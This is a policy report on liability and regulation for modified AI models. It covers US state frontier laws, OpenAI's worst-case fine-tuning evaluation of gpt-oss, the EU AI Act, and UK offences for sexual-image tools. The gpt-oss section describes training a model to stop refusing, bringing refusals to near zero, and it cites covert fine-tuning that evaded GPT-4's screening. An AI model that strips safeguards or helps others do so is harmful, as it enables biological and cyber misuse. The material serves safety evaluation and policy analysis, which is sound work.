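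### Penalties and lawsuits

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the original RAISE Act's maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The current amounts are small for a company that has spent over $100 million on a training run.

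None of the three laws gives people injured by a model a new right to sue. New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits over violations. In California, only the Attorney General can recover the civil penalty, though employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers can sue.

All three laws leave existing rights and remedies in place, so an injured person can still sue A, B or both, for example for negligence. The claimant might use A's published framework as evidence of the risks A knew about. But the statutes don't settle how a court should divide responsibility between A and B.

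Under New York's one provision on the subject, nothing in the RAISE Act prevents a large frontier developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. If B removed the safeguards from A's model, A can blame B, but the provision doesn't require a court to agree. It also doesn't make B a frontier developer, so B could be at fault for the harm without having had any duty under RAISE to prevent or report it.

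### Registration and enforcement by December 2026

New York has set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT announced its first full-time hire in September 2026. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law.

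Infobae, citing DIGIT's official page, reports that the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company determines that one has happened or learns facts that give it reason to believe so. National Law Review reports that the department has set quarterly deadlines for the summaries of risks from internal use. Neither point settles whose compute counts, but DIGIT could settle it for New York because the act lets the office make rules.

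A developer that fails to register when required can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The penalty is for failing to file a statement that the act requires, and only large frontier developers have to file one. A company that hosts or fine-tunes somebody else's model would therefore face the penalty only if it is itself a large frontier developer, even though the provision refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a spokesperson declined to give details on how the state would act against companies that don't register.

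DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. If a company appears on it only because it retrained another developer's model, that will be the first public sign of how modifiers read the definition. If no such company appears, that would be weaker evidence of how they read it, since few modifiers can have used 10^26 FLOP.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in 2026. Under the Illinois law, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 but don't need a framework until 2028. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the act will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The definition of "frontier developer" does badly on both criteria when one company continues training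 another's model.

### Federal law

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. IAPP says the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order doesn't itself cancel any state statute. That would take a federal law that overrides the statute (preemption) or a successful court challenge.

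McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a July 2026 law firm note on the Illinois act, reports that the federal government had still not acted on AI regulation. New York was opening its portal and forming its enforcement unit in November 2026, so the state evidently didn't think federal action had displaced its law.

The state laws also provide for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved as at least equally strict. Illinois would accept compliance with an approved federal standard in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

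## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing what fine-tuners could do before releasing the weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download and change. Before deciding on the release, its researchers tested what a hostile modifier could do by fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise.

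SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to plan for modifications like these, while the state laws that replaced it mostly let each developer decide how to handle them in its own framework. OpenAI acted under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels and sets conditions for release. The case shows how much an original developer can learn before release about how others might modify its model.

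### Why the testing came first

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the basic reason for testing before release, which is that once the weights are out, attackers can fine-tune the model, and OpenAI can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. If OpenAI finds a flaw in a model it hosts, it can fix the flaw for every user at once. With gpt-oss, it can publish a better version, but the old copies keep working, and people who want to exploit the flaw have no reason to update.

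A developer that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service keeps much more control:

| Stage | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the modification | Can vet the customer and screen the training examples | Can set licence terms |
| During training | Runs the training and can stop it | Usually doesn't know about it |
| While people use the modified model | Can test it and filter inputs and outputs | Can examine only the copies that people publish |
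| After harm | Can withdraw the model and close the account | Can improve only later versions |

These controls can be bypassed. Halawi and colleagues' covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 got past the screening of data and outputs. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that sophisticated attackers could bypass models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But after an attack on a hosted service, the developer can study what happened, change its filters and shut the customer out. A developer of open weights has to anticipate attacks that may come years later, from people with better tools than it had when it ran its tests.

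### How OpenAI modified its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one a good deal further. OpenAI used its own best training tools in the test, so in that respect its simulated attacker was probably stronger than most real ones.

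The researchers trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which reduced its refusal rate on them to nearly 0% without loss of general ability. They also trained it further on tasks in biology or cybersecurity and let it use tools, such as a web browser. They did not publish the resulting weights and described the training only in outline.

OpenAI tested whether the modified model would reach the level its framework calls "High". In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

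OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its own closed model, o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that refuses nothing. It had judged o3 to be below High, so a modified gpt-oss that scored lower was presumably below High too. OpenAI also compared the modified model with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 (the predecessor of the model that Cursor modified). If attackers could already download an equally capable model, releasing gpt-oss would add little to what they could do.

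Earlier open releases usually came with weaker evidence. Wallace and colleagues cite the 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, which measured how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates are useful to a company like B, which wants a well-behaved assistant, but they reveal little about what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker's first step will be to remove the refusals.

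### Biology: mostly abilities the model already had

The paper and the model card report four main biology tests:

| Test | Experts' score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the other open models |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (strong individual), 80% (consensus) | Between the two, level with Kimi K2 |
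| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (strong individual) | Below, but clearly ahead of the other open models |

The modified model knew a lot, but it was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That probably limits how much it could help a novice, who is likely to get some results that written instructions don't explain.

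SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. According to OpenAI, SecureBio still rated it below o3 for reliability and depth in a wider assessment that included manual attempts to misuse the model.

On the long questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts. Much of that gain came from knowledge the model had already acquired in OpenAI's own training, which the modifier only had to make available. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

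OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model did not reach High.

### Cybersecurity: more training for almost no gain

In cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant finds a hidden string by breaking into a program or website. They trained the model on 264 of these and tested it on a separate set at professional difficulty. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and according to the model card it stayed three points below o3's.

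OpenAI also had the model attack five small emulated networks, where it had to carry out several steps in a row. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the attacks unaided.

Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to improve the model's performance, including different training data and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but so many failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

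A modifier could gain little by removing refusals here, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general problem-solving, and some extra practice at hacking did not fix these weaknesses.

### How far the results can be trusted

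OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details about the training data, and had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols and built a new test from protocols that weren't available online.

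OpenAI chose not to repeat all the tests with a more elaborate setup around the model because it expected little benefit. That was a reasonable guess after the cybersecurity results, but this sort of shortcut makes a worst case look better than it is. Wallace and colleagues admit that their tools were basic, that their training data was fairly small and patchy, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the material OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the biology tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

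The paper and the model card disagree on some results. The paper puts the modified model one point ahead of o3 on practical knowledge, while the card puts o3 first. The paper also suggests that models had some success on the emulated networks with hints, but the card reports none. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and notes that its numbers aren't exactly comparable with the card's, which may explain the differences. They don't affect the conclusion, but they matter to anyone using these figures as a baseline for the next release.

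A harder problem is choosing what to compare the model with. When SecureBio did its assessment, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model available, and the modified gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would now add less risk, even though the model was no safer.

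OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But even with better testing, comparing each new model with those already released can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose five developers release models one after another, each slightly more useful to a weapon-maker than the last. Each developer can truthfully report that its model added little risk, yet the fifth model may be more dangerous than anything the first developer would have released. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and advise developers to consider total risk as well.

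### What compute measures and what it misses

OpenAI says the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the chip speed assumed above for SB 1047, this comes to:

2.1 × 10^6 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The true figure is probably lower. Only 5.1 billion of the model's 117 billion parameters are active for each token, so by the usual formula, reaching that total would have taken nearly 100 trillion training tokens. OpenAI says only that it trained the model on "trillions" of tokens.

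If a modifier uses the same chips as the original training run, with the same efficiency, chip-hours alone are enough to apply the EU's one-third rule. The threshold is 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million at $2 to $4 an hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker could be above or below that threshold. A budget of $1 million would buy 12% to 24% of the original compute. A budget of $9 million would pay for the entire training run again, so only a lack of expertise would stop the attacker from training such a model from scratch.

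*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Its estimates, mentioned above, let readers compare a modification's cost with its effect.

Suppose a single modification uses 1% of the original compute, C, and improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. The modifier uses 0.01C to get an improvement that would otherwise have taken another 4C, or 400 times as much. That 0.01C is 3% of the compute at which the EU's indicator would make the modifier a provider.

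The gpt-oss results suggest some caution about applying these 2023 figures to newer models. Several of the techniques in the survey did little for gpt-oss. For instance, taking the most common of several answers didn't improve its biology scores, and the extra methods in cybersecurity added at most four points. The models in the survey probably had more room for low-cost improvement than a model that its developer has already trained heavily to reason and use tools. If so, a typical modification may add less ability now than it did in 2023.

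Removing refusals is different, because it adds hardly any ability but still changes what people can do with the model. A compute threshold can't distinguish a fine-tune that removes refusals from one that teaches the model to write discharge letters if both used the same amount of compute. A threshold low enough to cover the first would also cover the second. Removing refusals mostly gives people access to knowledge the model gained in its original training, which is a good argument for making the original developer consider this modification.

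### Making open models harder to modify

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, so some researchers try to keep it out. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To see whether the halving had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After further training removed both models' refusals, they performed about equally well in biology.

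On this evidence, cutting biology data by half doesn't protect an open model. Wallace and colleagues also infer, more hopefully, that if removing the data weakened gpt-oss so little, an attacker may not gain much by putting it back.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues took filtering further by training a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and some with filters of different strengths. They released the models so that others could compare them. They also added safeguards to some models after the main training, including one that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. They report that a model combining strong filtering with two of these safeguards achieved the best resistance to tampering so far.

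These models are small. Training each one on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute estimated for gpt-oss-120b and too little to count as general-purpose under the EU's indicative test. It is uncertain whether the method works as well on frontier models, which may be able to infer what their training data left out. A model with a browser could also look up some of the missing knowledge, and browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement when OpenAI modified gpt-oss for biology.

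If strong filtering works on large models, compute would become a somewhat better measure of harmful modification, because the modifier would have to teach the model something new. A high compute threshold would still work poorly, because one of these small models would reach the one-third mark only after about 183 billion tokens of further training, probably far more text than the specialised literature on dangerous pathogens contains.

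### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act may not have required any of OpenAI's tests. It requires model evaluations and risk mitigation only for models in the systemic-risk class, and gpt-oss-120b is probably outside that class. Its training run would have stayed below 10^25 FLOP even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, although reinforcement learning may add to that total.

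OpenAI may also qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, which lifts the documentation duties, including the duty to record how the developer tested the model and what it found. An exempt developer could therefore publish a model like gpt-oss without testing it for hostile fine-tuning and without recording that it hadn't. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and are already fairly transparent. The weights are transparent, but people who can download them still don't know what an attacker could turn the model into.

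The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. It fails if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution or requires a separate commercial licence. Kimi's display condition is hard to classify because a licence may require credit to the author but may not impose limits that begin above a certain number of users.

The European Commission's guidelines permit proportionate restrictions on uses that would put public safety, security or fundamental rights at significant risk. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence together with a usage policy, so the policy has to stay within those limits. A ban on removing safeguards is less clearly allowed, because it restricts modification rather than use, and the guidelines describe modification as a right to alter the model freely. A developer that includes such a ban in its licence might lose the open-source exemption,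 even if the ban is meant to protect the public.

The developer also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission considers a developer to be charging if commercial users have to pay while academics don't, if users must buy support to get access, or if the model is only available through a website with advertisements. Requiring personal data for access generally counts too. Developers can sell optional extras, so OpenAI could sell support for gpt-oss as long as the model works without it.

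None of this helps a developer whose model is in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission says in its FAQ that open-source models in that class face the additional safety duties too. The Commission can also add a model to the class by decision, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. An open model that turned out to be very dangerous after modest fine-tuning would be an obvious candidate, but its weights would already be public by then.

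### What the Code of Practice asks about modification

Developers in the systemic-risk class can demonstrate compliance by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or by other adequate means. Following the chapter means using safeguards that withstand "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", given how the developer plans to distribute the model. Refusals alone could hardly justify an open release by that standard, since OpenAI's tests show how completely further training can remove them. A developer would have to show that the model isn't dangerous without refusals, or withhold the weights. The Code's examples of safeguards include withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually.

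Before release, the developer must also compare the model's risks when its safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss. The developer must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, and describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For an open model, a new fine-tuning method would surely be one such condition.

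After release, the developer must also gather information about how its model behaves in use, for instance by watching software repositories and public forums. It must give modifiers a way to report serious incidents to it or to the authorities. If its model was involved in a death, even indirectly, it must report this within ten days of learning of the involvement.

It must also update its risk report if the model's abilities change materially, "such as through further post-training". The Code doesn't specify whether this includes training by someone other than the developer. Even if that training isn't included, the Code also requires an update when a development suggests the original assessment was materially wrong, and the appearance of a dangerous fine-tune on a public website could well qualify.

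Other parts of the Code suit open-weight models poorly. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". It can take down its own download page, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. The duty also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so one company's open release can reduce other companies' security duties.

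### Whether such duties would end open release

Critics of SB 1047 feared that making developers responsible for later modifications would push them to keep their weights private. The gpt-oss case partly eases that concern, because OpenAI ran a demanding test and then released the model. But gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, not because its safeguards held, so the case is no evidence that a developer could safely release a model that does reach OpenAI's High capability threshold.

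That situation may come soon. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* puts open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the same gap holds for biology, open models would have reached that level by about mid-2026. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach it if progress continues, and say developers will need new methods to keep releasing them safely.

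Testing also costs money. OpenAI's imagined attacker has a budget about equal to the chip cost of the original training run, or $4.2 million to $8.4 million at the prices above. OpenAI may have spent much less on the exercise, but a rule that required testing on that scale could double the computing bill for a model of this size. Large companies could pay this, but a university group probably couldn't, and it wouldn't have OpenAI's training tools either. The Code allows simpler compliance for small companies and encourages developers to share testing methods, which would reduce the cost but wouldn't help a developer whose model did badly in the tests.

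Some users lose out if weights stay private. OpenAI points to health care, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted model, and reports that gpt-oss-120b came close to o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations. For privacy or cost reasons, Company B's hospitals might prefer an assistant that runs on their own machines.

As with SB 1047, the case for putting the duty on the original developer rests on timing. It is strongest for modifiers who download the original, change it in private and tell nobody. A website can take down a published version that has had its refusals removed, and a regulator can fine a company that uses one carelessly, but neither can act against a modifier it doesn't know about. Companies like B operate openly and can test their own products, so the original developer doesn't have to bear the whole duty for them.

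Some proposals fall between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing a model's degree of openness on its demonstrated safety and the context of its use. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests setting stricter conditions for more advanced models, and it raises the possibility that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users.

Verification would help only if those users couldn't pass the weights on. The EU guidelines allow a developer to check who downloads an open-source model, but the licence must still let every recipient redistribute it, so the developer can't control who gets the weights from the users it has vetted. To keep control it would have to forbid redistribution, and the model would then no longer count as open-source under the Act. A developer of a model in the systemic-risk class would lose nothing under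 the Act by doing this, since the open-source exemption doesn't cover such models anyway.

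## Sexual-image tools: rules based on purpose and safeguards

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for harms that nobody was yet known to have caused with it, but people already commonly use image models to make sexual pictures of real adults and of children, sometimes after modifying a model for the purpose. In 2026 the EU and the UK passed laws against the tools involved. Liability depends on what a tool is for and, under some of the rules, on whether its supplier took reasonable steps to prevent abuse. The laws set no compute threshold.

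### Modified and unmodified models

An image model makes pictures from a written description or alters an existing photograph. Some, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, have weights that anyone can download. A modifier can fine-tune one of these models on photographs of one person until it can reproduce their likeness. The result is often an adapter, a small file that users load on top of the original weights.

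The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that offenders train off-the-shelf models on large amounts of abuse imagery, or on the likeness of a specific child, and sell the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online, identified a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

Unmodified models cause harm too, as the chatbot Grok did in the form its owner supplied. Grok gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, and people used the feature to fill the social network X with sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

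Official figures don't show how much of the harm comes from each route. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The factsheet also lists 3,443 videos in 2025, and its percentage increase implies only about 13 the year before. These counts aren't broken down by the model that produced the images or videos.

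The models of named victims are a partial exception to the shortage of verified cases that Williams and colleagues noted, because an off-the-shelf model is unlikely to be able to reproduce a particular child's face. But the 128 names don't show how many images people made with these models.

### What the EU prohibits

The EU ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The second category excludes cartoonish pictures and pictures of people who can't be identified. The same regulation also sets out how an original provider must help a new one (Mondaq, 2026).

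The article itself, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, limits the ban to three situations:

- Someone supplies an AI system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- Someone supplies a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer uses any system for the purpose of making it.

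A supplier can break either of the first two rules on the day of release, before anyone has made an image. SB 1047's penalties for unsafe conduct, by contrast, required harm or an imminent threat.

The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who uses an app to digitally undress a classmate in a photograph is probably outside the ban. The regulation leaves national criminal law intact, and that law still applies to the teenager.

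### Whether a set of weights is a "system"

The ban covers only AI *systems*. Recital 97 of the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The 2026 regulation also distinguishes the two, since its provision on detecting bias covers "AI systems and models". A file of weights alone is therefore probably not a system, and an adapter is even less likely to be one because it can't run without the original model.

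Recital 12 of the regulation gives some support for a broader reading. It lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, both of which take place while a developer trains the model, and it mentions open-source releases. But this language also fits complete systems. A developer that publishes weights together with software to run them and a page for typing prompts has arguably released a system, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

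### A developer, a fine-tuner and an app

Suppose Company A develops a general image model, a modifier publishes an adapter for undressing real people, and an app lets customers use the two together.

Company A doesn't intend the abuse, so whether it breaks the ban depends on its safeguards. If it offers the model on its own website and customers can get nude pictures of real people by rewording a prompt, A breaks the ban unless its safeguards were reasonable and adequate. If A publishes only the weights, the ban probably doesn't apply to it.

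A complete open-source release that produces the forbidden pictures only with the adapter falls between these two cases. A would argue that adding an adapter is a "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. The adapter does change the output a great deal, but "without requiring" seems to be about how much a user has to do, and loading a ready-made file takes little effort or skill. On that reading, A's compliance could depend on what strangers have put online.

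The modifier's purpose is obviously abusive, so neither safeguards nor compute would matter. But the adapter alone is probably not an AI system. The AI Act also defines placing something on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who posts the file for free. The person who did the most to enable the abuse may therefore escape the EU ban on supply.

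The app is the easiest case. It supplies a complete system for a prohibited purpose, and it doesn't matter that its owner trained nothing.

The ban doesn't mention later distribution, so a website that only stores the adapter, or an app store that lists the app, is in a different position. The European Commission is applying the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to these companies. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were limiting the spread of "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

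### The two UK offences

In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the offence covers weights and adapters whether or not they amount to a system. A hosting service commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it knows.

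The offence doesn't apply to the original developer of a general model unless the developer made the model for this use. The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The factsheet can't bind a court, but the wording of the offence supports this reading. A model that is merely capable of producing such images isn't "made or adapted" for producing them, and the section doesn't make it a crime to leave out safeguards.

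Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a companion offence for tools that make fake intimate images, and this one could apply to a developer. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused had made or supplied the tool for that use, so a company can't escape by saying it intended something else. It has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. A company that sold a photo editor with hints about undressing people would be at risk, while the developer of an ordinary image model probably wouldn't be. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), describes the offences as covering "nudification tools", which also suggests a narrow target.

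| | EU ban | UK child-image offence | UK intimate-image offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers bare weights or an adapter? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches the developer of a general model? | Yes, if it supplies a system without adequate safeguards | No, unless made for this use | Only if a reasonable person would think it was for this use |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover | Five years in prison | Three years in prison |
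| Status | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

In August, the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72, which contains the child-image offence, as "prospective". The offence may have come into force since then. Making, possessing or distributing the images was already a crime in the UK.

### Ten hours of training

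The Commission's example image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train, so under the one-third rule, somebody who modified it would become a provider after using about 67,000 chip-hours. Suppose an abusive adapter takes ten hours on one chip of the same kind. That is less than a six-thousandth of the threshold, so by the Commission's indicator the modifier has no duties as a model provider. But if the same person sells the adapter inside a nudification app, the maximum fine is more than twice what a provider of a general-purpose model faces for breaking its duties. An app that used only prompts and changed no weights would risk the same fine.

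Unlike SB 1047 and the EU's systemic-risk duties, the ban applies to systems of any size, so the original developer of a small image system can be liable for failing to prevent something it never intended.

The disadvantage is that purpose is harder to establish than a number of chip-hours. A regulator would have to examine the supplier's advertising, sample pictures and training data. That is simple when a file carries a victim's name. But suppose one modifier publishes an adapter that makes nude pictures of invented adults, and another publishes one that reproduces an actor's face. Each has lawful uses, but a user who loads both can make the pictures the EU prohibits. Compute rules have a similar weakness when small modifications are made in a chain.

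### What is reasonable for open weights

The phrase "reasonable and adequate" arguably gives developers of open-weight systems very little guidance. The safeguards listed in recital 12 include data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and pictures, and abuse detection. Only some of these still work after release. The effect of data cleaning stays in the weights until somebody trains the missing material back in. A user who runs the software at home can often delete a filter, and the developer can't detect abuse on a computer it can't access.

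The same European Union recital partly answers this. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. The developer must plan for foreseeable ways around them, but only those that need no significant technical modification. If people do get around them, the corrections the developer must make depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. A developer that can't recall old copies would presumably have to fix the next version.

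That makes the duty more realistic but not much clearer. A filter that anyone can switch off by deleting a line of code would hardly be adequate, since its removal is foreseeable and takes no skill. Removing nude pictures from the training data would probably be harder to undo, but it would also weaken the model for lawful uses such as medical illustration, and nobody has yet decided whether the rule requires it. *Deep Ignorance* tested data filtering on language models, and its results may not carry over to image models.

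Proving that safeguards work is difficult. OpenAI could decide on its own to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible and measure the result, but a developer that did this with child abuse imagery could be committing a crime. The EU regulation accepts testing for compliance where national law provides a defence, and the UK act allows a minister to permit chosen organisations to possess these tools for testing. A small developer without these legal protections may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether its model can produce nudity at all.

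Developers have to comply with the ban before the Commission's guidelines on it are final. The Commission published a draft on the day the ban began to apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new rules, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out.

### Who enforces the ban

The AI Office supervises a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others, including a typical app that runs someone else's model.

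Many of those authorities aren't ready. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying reporting by Politico, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators when the ban began, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. It also cites the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites still accessible that day. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the finding shows that these nine sites hadn't withdrawn in advance.

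Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). These companies have revenue to lose and staff to work on safeguards. Someone who posts an adapter anonymously has neither, and is more likely to worry about the police than about a fine from a market regulator.

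## Substantial modification in EU law: high-risk systems and product liability

The EU's ban on sexual-image tools depends on what a system is for. Purpose also matters under Article 25 of the AI Act, which determines when someone who changes a high-risk AI system takes over its provider's duties. The new Product Liability Directive determines who must pay when a defective product, including a modified one, injures someone. Both laws use the term "substantial modification", and neither measures it in training compute.

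An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks, control the quality of the training data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements.

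### Three ways to become the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the Commission's up-to-date copy of the text. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
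- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

The first provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the one-third rule for models, however, the original developer remains the provider of its model, and the modifier becomes the provider of a new one.

A modification is substantial if the first conformity assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the system to assess current employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and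 adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then need a new conformity assessment, but wouldn't have to repeat tests on aspects the changes didn't affect.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's settings to change how much each criterion counts. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. According to Schnurr, the classification depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. Because adjusting the settings involves no training, a company could become the provider of a high-risk system without using any training compute.

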